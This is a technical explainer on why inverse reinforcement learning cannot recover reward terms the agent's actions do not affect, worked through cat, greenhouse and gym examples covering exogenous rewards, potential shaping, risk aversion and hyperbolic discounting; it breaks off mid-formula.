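# Action-independent reward terms and why inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover them

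## What inverse reinforcement learning observes, and what makes a reward term action-independent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent values from what it does. The agent can be a driver, an animal, a firm or a computer program. An observer records the agent's actions, assumes they serve some goal, and looks for a reward function, a numerical score that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

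Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. Economists took up similar questions about utility functions in the 1970s. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems are optimising. They ran into a problem they called degeneracy, which is that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

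One source of that surplus is outcomes that a person cares about but cannot affect. For example, she may care a great deal about an election on another continent, where she has no vote, and still catch the same train to work whichever side she favours. An observer cannot learn which side that is from her commute, however many mornings they record.

### The agent's problem

IRL usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It also needs one or more starting states. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of every action. An agent following a policy collects a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its discounted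 return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards, so it equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The advantage of a, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse that action is than what the policy does on average in s.

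Suppose a cat lives in a cold hall and a warm kitchen. Each minute it either stays or crosses to the other room. It gets a reward of 1 for every minute that begins in the kitchen and 0 for every minute that begins in the hall, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to cross from the hall to the kitchen and stay there. Under that policy, the kitchen has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the hall has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 because the rewards start one minute later.

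| The cat is in the | It decides to | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hall | stay | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 |
| hall | cross | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| kitchen | stay | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| kitchen | cross | 9.1 | 10 | −0.9 |

In each room, the cat gets the same immediate reward whether it stays or crosses, so one action can be better than the other only because of where the cat ends up.

### From rewards to behaviour, and back

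A reward function does not imply any behaviour by itself. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from actions by inverting an assumption about how the agent chooses actions given its rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumption a behavioural model.

The simplest behavioural model is the optimal agent, which always takes an action with the highest Q in its current state. An optimal cat in the hall always crosses to the kitchen, and would still do so if the kitchen's reward were 2 or 0.01. An observer using this model therefore learns that the kitchen is better than the hall, but not by how much. The model also allows no mistakes, so if the cat stays in the hall for even one minute, no positive kitchen reward can explain its behaviour.

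The usual alternative is the entropy-regularised agent, which takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often. It maximises the expected return plus a bonus for randomness: at each step it collects λ times the entropy of its own choice probabilities, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads them. The policy that solves this problem has a fixed form known as the softmax:

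π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Here the sum runs over all actions b available in s, and Q and V now include future entropy bonuses as well as rewards. The agent approaches optimal behaviour as λ shrinks towards zero, and its choices become more even as λ grows. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The frequency of an action therefore measures its advantage, and the reward affects that frequency only through the advantage.

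With λ set to 1, the hall is worth about 12.4 to the cat and the kitchen about 13.4, more than before because the randomness bonus now counts. Crossing from the hall is still worth 0.9 more than staying, so the cat crosses in 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or 71%, of its minutes there. If the kitchen's reward were 2, it would cross in 86% of them. An observer can therefore infer something about the size of a reward from how often the cat crosses, but only relative to λ, which the observer has to know or assume.

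Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical reason for modelling a person with the entropy bonus. It lets an algorithm treat poor choices as random mistakes, so any record of behaviour has some probability under the model. Skalse and Abate suggest a psychological reason: people may prefer policies that still work after a few random moves. For example, a traveller may take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because a missed connection would lose more time than the faster route saves. An optimal agent that never makes mistakes might take the faster route.

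Econometricians derived the same formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always picks the best option, but its choices look random to an observer who cannot see the private shocks to its payoffs. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models yield identical choice probabilities when the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. An observer who records only states and actions therefore cannot distinguish a cat that randomises from one that responds to private shocks.

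The Boltzmann-rational agent is similar, but it applies the softmax to the optimal agent's Q-function, which leaves out the future entropy bonuses. Most questions about what behaviour determines have the same answer under both softmax models.

None of these models describes people accurately, and Skalse and Abate find that even a mild mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. That is a serious problem for IRL in practice, but it is a separate one, because a reward term can be impossible to recover even when the observer's behavioural model is exactly right.

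### What unlimited watching can settle

A reward function, or a part of one, is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely, sometimes up to a stated change such as adding a constant. An observer who has watched the cat for ten minutes will be unsure about many things, most of which would become clear with more watching. Identifiability concerns the uncertainty that would remain however long the observer watched.

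Cao and colleagues show why it is reasonable to assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy and the complete transition probabilities. If an entropy-regularised agent keeps returning to every state, the share of visits to state s on which it takes action a converges to π(a|s), and the same counting gives the transition probabilities. If the reward is still ambiguous under this assumption, the ambiguity is not due to sample size.

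*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes that ambiguity by treating a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data an agent with that reward would produce. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), so every possible reward function belongs to exactly one group. With unlimited data, an observer can identify the group containing the true reward but has no evidence favouring one member of that group over another. As Kang puts it for statisticians, no estimator can distinguish two reward functions that generate data with the same distribution.

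The cat's reward has company in its group. Suppose that the kitchen pays nothing for the minutes that begin there, and that the cat instead gets 0.9 for every minute that ends there, whether it crossed in or stayed put. Under this second reward function the two rooms are worth the same, since the same two options with the same payoffs are open to the cat in each. Making for the kitchen still beats making for the hall by 0.9, so the cat crosses from the hall 71% of the time, exactly as before. (The step from the first reward function to the second is an instance of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s', for some function Φ of the state.)

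Cao and colleagues also count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. For the cat, that means four rewards, two observed frequencies and two undetermined numbers. The undetermined numbers correspond to the values of the states. For any choice of V(hall) and V(kitchen), exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed behaviour. The observer can therefore see how much the agent prefers one action to another in each state, but not how good it is to be in that state.

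For an optimal agent, the groups of rewards that fit the same behaviour are much larger than for an entropy-regularised one. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full list of the optimal actions in every state determines the reward only up to changes that leave the set of optimal actions the same. Every positive kitchen reward belongs to one such group, along with many stranger candidates. Because an entropy-regularised agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward, a term that remains hidden there is a harder case than one hidden only because the observer assumed perfect optimality.

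### Two properties that share a name

The phrase "action-independent" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them makes two compatible claims look contradictory. Cao and colleagues use it for rewards that are a function of the state alone, and they derive conditions under which an observer can recover such rewards up to a constant. The phrase can also describe a reward term that the agent's actions don't affect, which an observer cannot recover.

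The formula for a state-only reward contains the state but not the action. Kang uses this term and notes that Cao and colleagues call such rewards action-independent. The kitchen reward is state-only because it is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, regardless of what the cat does in that minute. But the cat's actions determine which room it is in next, so they have a large effect on the total reward it collects. Starting from the hall, the return is 9 if the cat follows the best policy and 0 if it never moves.

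Here, a reward term is action-independent if, from each state the agent can reach, its expected discounted total is the same under every policy.

If the door is now locked and nothing else changes, the reward function is still 1 for each minute in the kitchen. The cat can still choose to cross, but it just bumps into the door. Whatever it does, a cat that starts in the kitchen collects 10 and a cat that starts in the hall collects 0. The definition allows these totals to differ because it only compares policies from the same state. Both actions have an advantage of exactly zero, so an entropy-regularised cat tries the door in half of its minutes, in either room. It would do the same if the reward per minute in the kitchen were 2 or −5.

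So the same reward function is action-independent when the door is locked but not when it is open. Whether a term is action-independent depends on both the reward and the transition probabilities.

An action-independent term doesn't have to be state-only, either. Subtracting the first of the cat's two reward functions from the second leaves a term that gives +0.9 for each minute that ends in the kitchen and −1 for each minute that begins there. With the door open, the cat's choice affects how much the term gives in a given minute. But each +0.9 is followed in the next minute by a −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so the two cancel. Only the −1 for a cat that starts in the kitchen remains, and that is fixed before the cat chooses anything. The term therefore totals −1 from the kitchen and 0 from the hall under every policy, which is why the two reward functions produced the same behavior.

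We can explain why inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover action-independent reward terms from the definitions alone. Let W(s) be the total that such a term contributes from state s.

- Adding the term to a reward function raises the return from s by W(s), and does so for every policy.
- The entropy bonuses depend on the policy and not on the reward, so they stay as they were.
- The ranking of policies from s is therefore unchanged, and so is the policy that comes out on top.

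The softmax formula gives the same result. The term raises Q(s, a) by W(s) for every action a and raises V(s) by the same amount, so the advantage does not change. Reward functions with and without the term therefore belong to the same group, however large the term is and however long the observer watches.

Skalse and Abate call a whole reward function trivial if every policy gets the same expected return under it. An action-independent term is a trivial reward inside a larger one, and it is troublesome because the larger one may be nontrivial. The cat behind the locked door may have plenty of other things to do in the hall, and its behaviour may be informative about all of them. An action-independent term can also come from an exogenous variable, which is a part of the state whose future depends neither on the agent's actions nor on the rest of the state.

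### Why not settle for the policy?

An action-independent term makes no difference to behaviour, so some purposes don't require recovering it. A programmer who wants a machine to copy a demonstrator can train it directly on pairs of states and actions, without a reward function. And when a learnt reward serves only to compute an optimal policy for the environment in which the observer learnt it, any reward function that produces the same data will do. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating the intended use as a second function, g, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the user needs from it. The ambiguity is harmless if all reward functions that produce the same data also give the same value of g.

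Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their conditions change, so a forecast based on the old rules will fail under new conditions. A forecaster therefore needs to know what produced the rules. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Danish car taxes, which have long been among the highest in the world and have hardly varied. With so little variation, a summary of how Danes buy cars could not show what they would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated consumers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then simulated the market under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

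Directing behaviour requires rewards for the same reason that forecasting it does. Rawat and Rust also describe an application to Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%. A route planner has to rank roads for journeys that nobody in the data made, which it can't do with a table of past turns.

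Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, behaviour in one environment places no constraint on the expected reward in another wherever their transition probabilities differ. Suppose the kitchen door sticks, so that the cat's attempts to cross from the hall work half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of ½ for both, or 100 for success and −99 for failure. The cat behaves identically in all three cases, because only the average enters Q. Once someone planes the door so that it always opens, the same attempt is worth 1, ½ or 100. The result does not apply to simpler rewards that don't depend on the outcome.

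With a simple state-only reward, a locked door is enough to prevent inverse reinforcement learning from recovering the reward. Suppose an observer watches a cat for a year and finds that it tries the locked kitchen door half the time. These records fit a kitchen reward of 1 per minute and a reward of −1 equally well, because trying the door never gets the cat into the kitchen. If the owner then removes the lock, the cat will cross from the hall in 71% of its minutes there if the reward is 1, but in only 29% if it is −1.

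## Rewards for things the agent cannot influence: the greenhouse and the weather

A gardener looks after one bed of plants in a greenhouse. Each day the soil is either moist or dry, and she either waters it or waits. Watering subtracts 1 from her reward and makes tomorrow's soil moist. Waiting subtracts nothing and leaves tomorrow's soil dry, whatever it is like today. Each day with moist soil adds 3 to her reward, because the plants grow.

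She also enjoys sunshine, and every sunny day is worth 10 to her. A sunny day follows a sunny day with probability 0.8, and a rainy day follows a rainy day with probability 0.6. The bed is under glass, so rain never reaches the soil. The discount factor γ is 0.9. (The greenhouse, its numbers and the calculations that use them are original to this reference.)

Without the weather, the gardener's best policy is to water every day. Watering subtracts 1 from today's reward and adds 3 to tomorrow's, which discounting reduces to 2.7, so it beats waiting by 1.7. Tomorrow's soil depends only on today's action, so moist soil is better than dry soil only by the 3 she collects today. Under this policy, moist soil has a value of 20 and dry soil a value of 17.

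The sunshine adds a second stream of rewards. Let W(sun) and W(rain) be its expected discounted total, starting from a sunny or a rainy day:

W(sun) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × W(sun) + 0.2 × W(rain))

W(rain) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.4 × W(sun) + 0.6 × W(rain))

The solution is W(sun) = 71.875 and W(rain) = 56.25. Both are much larger than the 20 that the soil is worth, so the weather accounts for most of what this gardener values. Here are her action values with and without the weather.

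| Today | Water, without weather | Wait, without weather | Water, with weather | Wait, with weather | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moist, sun | 20 | 18.3 | 91.875 | 90.175 | 1.7 |
| moist, rain | 20 | 18.3 | 76.25 | 74.55 | 1.7 |
| dry, sun | 17 | 15.3 | 88.875 | 87.175 | 1.7 |
| dry, rain | 17 | 15.3 | 73.25 | 71.55 | 1.7 |

The weather raises both entries in a row by the same amount, so watering beats waiting by 1.7 in every state, whether or not the reward includes the weather. An entropy-regularised gardener has slightly different values because of the randomness bonuses, but the same gap. With λ set to 1, she waters on 85% of days, and she would do the same if each sunny day were worth −10 to her.

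### Why the weather drops out

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this result. They divide the state into an exogenous part x, such as the weather, and an endogenous part e, such as the soil. They make two assumptions.

- **No influence.** The transition probabilities factor as P(e', x' | e, x, a) = P(x' | x) × P(e' | e, x, a). Tomorrow's weather depends on today's weather and on nothing else.
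- **Additive reward.** The reward is a sum r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a), in which the first term depends on the exogenous part alone.

Their proof works backwards from the last step. Write V(e, x; h) for the best expected return with h steps left, and m_exo and m_end for the averages of the two rewards. With one step left,

V(e, x; 1) = m_exo(x) + max_a m_end(e, x, a)

The exogenous reward is the same for every action, so it can be taken outside the maximum. With one step left, the value is therefore the sum of an exogenous value, V_exo(x; 1), and an endogenous value, V_end(e, x; 1).

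Now suppose the value splits in this way with h − 1 steps left. With h steps left it is

V(e, x; h) = m_exo(x) + max_a { m_end(e, x, a) + γE[V_exo(x'; h − 1)] + γE[V_end(e', x'; h − 1)] }

By the no-influence condition, the distribution of x' depends only on x. The middle term inside the braces is then the same for every action, and it can move outside the maximum. That leaves two separate equations, one for the exogenous value:

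V_exo(x; h) = m_exo(x) + γE[V_exo(x'; h − 1)]

and one for the endogenous value:

V_end(e, x; h) = max_a { m_end(e, x, a) + γE[V_end(e', x'; h − 1)] }

The value therefore also splits with h steps left and, by induction, with any number of steps left. The first equation contains no action and no maximum, so it describes an uncontrolled process that produces rewards at each step. The second describes an ordinary MDP, and any policy optimal for it is also optimal for the full problem. The greenhouse values above are the limit as h grows.

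Dietterich and colleagues state the result for optimal policies. It also holds for the entropy-regularised agent, because the entropy bonuses belong in the second equation.

The no-influence condition requires only that the gardener not affect the weather; the weather may still affect the soil. Suppose she takes the glass off, so that a rainy day leaves the soil moist whether or not she waters. Watering then lowers her reward by 1 on a rainy day and still raises it by 1.7 on a sunny day. With λ at 1, she waters on 85% of sunny days and 27% of rainy ones. This difference is evidence that she knows what rain does to soil, not that she has feelings about the weather. The 10 she gets for a sunny day is still in the first equation, and she would behave the same way if it were −10.

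*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines exogenous variables more strictly, requiring that they affect neither the controllable part of the state nor the reward. In its example, a person walks along a forest trail while birds fly overhead. The birds' movements follow a pattern, but the walker can ignore them. This definition suits the paper's aim of stopping a learning algorithm from wasting effort on irrelevant detail. However, it excludes the case that matters for inferring rewards, in which the walker came to see the birds and her reward depends on them.

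The simplest exogenous variable is one that never changes. If the greenhouse has a view of the sea that is worth g to the gardener every day, then W = g + γW, which gives W = g/(1 − γ). A view worth 2 a day adds 20 to every value and has no effect on her watering. (This relies on the task running on for ever, since a constant reward can affect an agent that is able to end the task.)

### What the weather does to a learner

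So far the gardener has known the transition probabilities and rewards. If she has to learn them by trial and error, the weather makes it hard to see the effect of her choices, which is why Dietterich and colleagues took up the subject. On any given day the weather moves her reward by 10, while her choice is worth 1.7. If she waters in a rainy week and waits in a sunny one, waiting will look better. She needs many trials for the weather's effect to average out.

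Dietterich and colleagues quantify this for a learner who estimates a policy's value by running it repeatedly and averaging the returns. To be within ε of the truth, except with probability δ, it is enough to run Var/(δε²) trials, where Var is the variance of the return. Removing the exogenous reward lowers this number exactly when

Var(exogenous return) > −2 × Cov(exogenous return, endogenous return)

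If the two returns are uncorrelated, as they are for a gardener who always waters in the greenhouse, removing the weather reward always helps. If they tend to move in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and removing the weather reward can leave the learner with a noisier signal.

The team tested this with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it slightly after every step. All the learners saw the full state and differed only in their training reward. For an initial period, every learner used the full reward. The researchers then searched the recorded data for parts of the state whose next value could be predicted just as well without knowing the action or the rest of the state. They fitted a linear regression of the reward on those parts, subtracted its predictions from the reward, and trained some of the learners on the remainder.

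Their main practical case was a mobile phone network with 105 cells. The agent set the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band, and its reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many people use their phones, which the operator can't control. The researchers built a simulator by joining pieces of five days of hourly records. Learners trained on the reduced reward settled on a policy after 165 steps. By then, learners trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement over the manufacturer's recommended setting, and they needed another 90 steps to make the rest.

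A second experiment tested the covariance condition with an artificial system in which the two rewards were negatively correlated. The variance of the exogenous return was 0.235, less than the 0.388 on the other side of the inequality, so removing the exogenous reward should have slowed learning. It did slow learning when the researchers gave the learner the true endogenous reward. Learners that had to estimate the split between the two rewards learned as fast as the one using the full reward, apparently because the search had found more exogenous variation that the researchers hadn't noticed when they designed the problem.

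In a system with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables, learners using the estimated split did substantially better than the learner with the full reward, although the runs in both artificial systems were too short for Q-learning to find the best policy. Another experiment simulated a car choosing its route to the office in traffic that changed at each step. Removing the effect of traffic from the reward made learning much faster. Traffic in this simulation changed the reward by the same amount on every road, but real congestion is worse on some roads than on others, so a driver's choice of route can reveal how much she minds it.

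*Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023) presents the same decomposition and also attributes slow learning to the variation that the exogenous reward adds, which the agent cannot control. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who watched the gardener while she was still learning might notice that she was slow to settle on watering and guess that something was adding noise to her reward. That clue disappears once she has finished learning, and even while it lasts, variance alone wouldn't show whether she liked the sun, since a reward of −10 for a sunny day adds as much noise as a reward of 10.

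### A test for any reward term

Exogenous rewards are one kind of action-independent term. A single equation covers all of them. A term g(s, a) is action-independent exactly when there is some function W of the state for which

g(s, a) = W(s) − γE[W(s')]

holds for every action a in every state s the agent can reach, where s' is the next state. The proof has two short halves.

Suppose first that g is action-independent, and let W(s) be its total from s. If an agent in s takes any action a and then follows any policy, the total is g(s, a) + γE[W(s')]. Every policy gives the same total, so this must equal W(s), and rearranging gives the equation.

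Now suppose the equation holds. Under any policy, the first step contributes W(s₀) − γE[W(s₁)] to the expected discounted total, the second contributes γE[W(s₁)] − γ²E[W(s₂)], and so on. Everything cancels except W(s₀) and a remainder that shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and W takes only finitely many values. The total is therefore W(s₀) under every policy.

One can test a term by picking any policy, computing the term's total W under it, and checking whether the equation also holds for the other actions. For the weather, W(s) − γE[W(s')] is 71.875 − 61.875 = 10 on a sunny day and 56.25 − 56.25 = 0 on a rainy day. These are the gardener's rewards for sun and rain, whether she waters or waits.

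As with the cat's two reward functions, a term can pass the test even though it concerns things the agent *can* influence. Suppose a term adds 2 to the gardener's reward on every day with moist soil and subtracts 1.8 every time she waters. The 1.8 she loses today exactly cancels the discounted value of the 2 she gains tomorrow. With this term included, watering subtracts 2.8 and moist soil adds 5, so watering still beats waiting by 0.9 × 5 − 2.8 = 1.7, and an observer cannot tell this gardener from the original one.

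If an agent is entropy-regularised and acts in one known environment, an observer can recover its expected reward function except for terms that pass the test. Suppose two expected reward functions r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy, and let V₁ and V₂ be their values, including entropy bonuses. The policy fixes the advantages, so r₁ + γE[V₁(s')] − V₁(s) equals r₂ + γE[V₂(s')] − V₂(s) for every action. The difference r₁ − r₂ therefore satisfies the equation with W = V₁ − V₂. Cao and colleagues likewise found one undetermined number per state. The greenhouse has four states, so any four values of W give a reward function that fits the gardener's behaviour. Terms that depend only on the weather account for two of these four dimensions.

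### Potential shaping, and what its theorem rules out

With Φ = −W, the right-hand side of the test becomes γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), which is potential shaping averaged over the possible next states. Potential shaping comes from work on making reinforcement learning faster. Programmers often give a learning agent extra rewards as hints, but these can teach it the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a simulated bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and the programmer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forwards then earns 2 and moving back earns −1, so the bicycle gets more reward by going round in a loop than by reaching the goal. In 1998, researchers saw this happen in a more realistic simulation, where the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

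The remedy is to subtract reward when the agent loses progress it was rewarded for. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Klassen shows why by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal action values. This gives the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). The values of all actions in s shift by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The same shift applies to the values of every policy, including bad ones.

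Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added term may change the optimal policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". The weather payment seems to be a counterexample, because no potential function produces it and yet adding it doesn't affect the gardener's watering. She gets 10 on a sunny day whatever the next day brings. For a potential function to produce a payment that doesn't depend on tomorrow's weather, Φ would have to be the same for sun and rain, but then the payment would also be the same for both.

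The condition at the end of the quotation resolves this. The converse is about terms that are safe to add without knowing the transition probabilities. For any term that isn't potential shaping, there is some environment in which adding it changes what is optimal. For example, if the gardener could travel each morning to wherever the sun is shining, the payment of 10 would lead her to do so. In the greenhouse, the transition probabilities are known and she can't affect the weather, so the payment only has to match potential shaping on average, which it does. Shaping with Φ = −W pays 7.1875 when sun follows sun and 21.25 when rain follows sun, and with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that averages exactly 10.

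The less an observer assumes about the environment, the fewer reward terms they can be sure make no difference. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential shaping is still the only safe addition when the observer has some partial knowledge of the transition probabilities. At the other extreme, Skalse and colleagues describe every transformation that preserves optimal policies in one given task. The important case for inverse reinforcement learning is a known environment, where the averaged version is the right one.

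### When the weather changes what an action is worth

The proof above needs the reward to be a sum of r_exo and r_end. Every reward function meets that condition, because one can always set r_exo to zero and put everything into r_end. The theorem is therefore best read as a rule about what an observer can subtract from a reward without changing behaviour. The observer can subtract any term that depends only on the weather, but may have to keep terms that combine the weather with the soil or the action.

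Suppose the gardener dislikes working in the rain, so watering subtracts 2 from her reward on a rainy day and 1 on a sunny one. Watering is then better than waiting by 0.7 in the rain and by 1.7 in the sun, and with λ = 1 she waters on 67% of rainy days and 85% of sunny ones. An observer can infer from those frequencies that she dislikes watering in the rain, but not what a sunny day is worth to her when she stays indoors.

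An observer can also recover a reward that depends on the weather and the soil together. Suppose the plants grow only in sunlight, so that moist soil gives a reward of 3 on sunny days and nothing on rainy ones. Sunny days tend to follow each other, so watering is worth more when the sun is out. It beats waiting by 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.16 on a sunny day and by 0.9 × 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.08 on a rainy one. She waters on 76% of sunny days and 52% of rainy ones. An observer who knows that watering always reduces the reward by 1 has two equations for two unknowns, and can infer that moist soil is worth 3 more than dry soil on sunny days and the same as dry soil on rainy ones.

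All of this information about how she values the weather concerns the difference in reward between moist and dry soil. The observer can add any amount to the reward for a sunny day without changing her watering, as long as they add the same amount for both kinds of soil. A gardener for whom a sunny day is worth 10 with dry soil and 13 with moist soil behaves exactly like one for whom it is worth −10 and −7.

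### When the agent cares about risk

Every result so far assumes that the agent maximises the *expected* total, which lets us separate the weather's contribution from the rest. People don't always do this. Many would take a guaranteed reward of 9 over an even chance of 0 or 25, although the gamble averages 12.5.

We can model such a person as maximising the expected square root of her total. Whether she gambles then depends on what else she will get.

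| Background total | Sure 9 | Even chance of 0 or 25 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √9 = 3 | (√0 + √25)/2 = 2.5 | sure 9 |
| 100 | √109 ≈ 10.44 | (√100 + √125)/2 ≈ 10.59 | gamble |

The background is fully action-independent, since she gets the same amount each time, whatever she chooses. It still affects her choice, because the square root flattens out as totals grow, so a bad result matters less to a richer person. Her choice switches at a background of about 2.16. An observer who knew about the square root could tell from this one choice whether her background was above or below 2.16, and a series of different gambles would narrow it down further.

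If the background is uncertain, a gardener with this attitude may also want to insure against it. If sunshine is worth 10 to her and she is offered a fair bet on tomorrow's weather, she has a reason to bet a little on rain, so that she wins something on the day she would otherwise miss out. If she enjoys rain instead, she should bet on sun. A gardener who maximises her expected total is indifferent to the bet in both cases.

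How much an observer could learn about the background reward from the agent's risk aversion depends on its exact form. If the agent maximises the expected value of −exp(−k × total), with k above zero, a fixed background reward multiplies every option's score by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Knowing that the agent is risk-averse is therefore not enough to find hidden rewards. The observer would also need to know the shape of the agent's utility curve, and would have to learn it from the same choices.

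### When the agent discounts differently

Psychologists have found that hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + kt) for a reward t steps away and some constant k, usually describe how people and other animals discount future rewards better than exponential weights, γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what we can infer from the behaviour of an agent with such non-exponential weights.

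An agent of this kind can change its mind just because time has passed. In an example from Skalse and Abate, k is 1 and a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (30). Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worth doing. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership.

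An observer of any of the three cannot infer the reward for sunshine. Skalse and Abate do not discuss exogenous rewards, so this argument is original to this reference. Let d(t) be the weight on a reward t days ahead, and give the greenhouse a season of fixed length, since their results need tasks that are certain to end. The sunshine's contribution is the sum of d(t) times the expected reward for sun on day t. This sum does not depend on the gardener's actions, whichever weights she uses. On any given day, sunshine therefore adds the same amount to the value of watering as to the value of waiting, so it does not affect her choice between them.

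Potential shaping is less robust, because it relies on a reward today cancelling a reward tomorrow discounted by γ. An observer could not tell the original gardener from one whose reward is −2.8 for watering and 5 for moist soil. If both are instead naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters with k = 1, they give tomorrow half the weight of today. On any day but the last, watering then beats waiting by 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 for the first gardener. For the second, the difference is 5/2 − 2.8 = −0.3, so waiting is better. With the same softmax as before, the first waters on 62% of days and the second on 43%, so an observer can now detect a term that was action-independent under exponential discounting.

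Other terms become hidden in its place. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated softmax agents still leaves one number per state undetermined, as it did with exponential discounting. They redefine shaping as any change to the reward that lowers Q(s, a) by the same Φ(s) for every action in s, and show that such a change exists for every choice of Φ. But the change no longer has a simple formula. One has to compute it backwards from the end of the task, and it depends on the transition probabilities.

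They also show that this ambiguity can matter a good deal to anyone who wants to help the agent act on its considered preferences. In almost any environment, if the agent's weight on the next step differs from γ, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. In the greenhouse, suppose a hyperbolic gardener gains 1.5 from watering, which she enjoys, and loses 2 on every day that the soil is moist, because she hates the smell. Watering beats waiting by 1.5 − 2/2 = 0.5 for her, so she waters as often as the gardener who loses 1 by watering and gains 3 from moist soil. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gardener who gains from moist soil should go on watering, but the one who hates the smell should stop, because she would lose 1.8 from the smell and gain only 1.5 from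 watering.

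## Constant rewards in tasks that run on and tasks the agent can end

In inverse reinforcement learning, a constant can be the agent's whole reward function or an extra amount added to rewards that vary, such as the pleasure of a sea view that an agent in a greenhouse gets whatever it does. People often confuse the two because an observer may be unable to rule out either. If the agent is entropy-regularised, only the first problem disappears.

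### A reward that is nothing but a constant

Suppose the gardener gets a reward of 5 every day, whatever she does and whatever happens. No policy collects more than any other, so every policy is optimal. An observer who assumes an optimal agent can therefore use this reward function to explain a gardener who always waters, one who never waters and one who waters only in the rain. This is the most extreme case of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. It also notes that an agent whose reward really is constant may do anything, so it may happen to behave like an agent with strong preferences.

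The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives Ng and Russell's condition for a policy to be optimal, which separates the two kinds of constant. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π hold the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a those for taking action a everywhere. The policy is optimal if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

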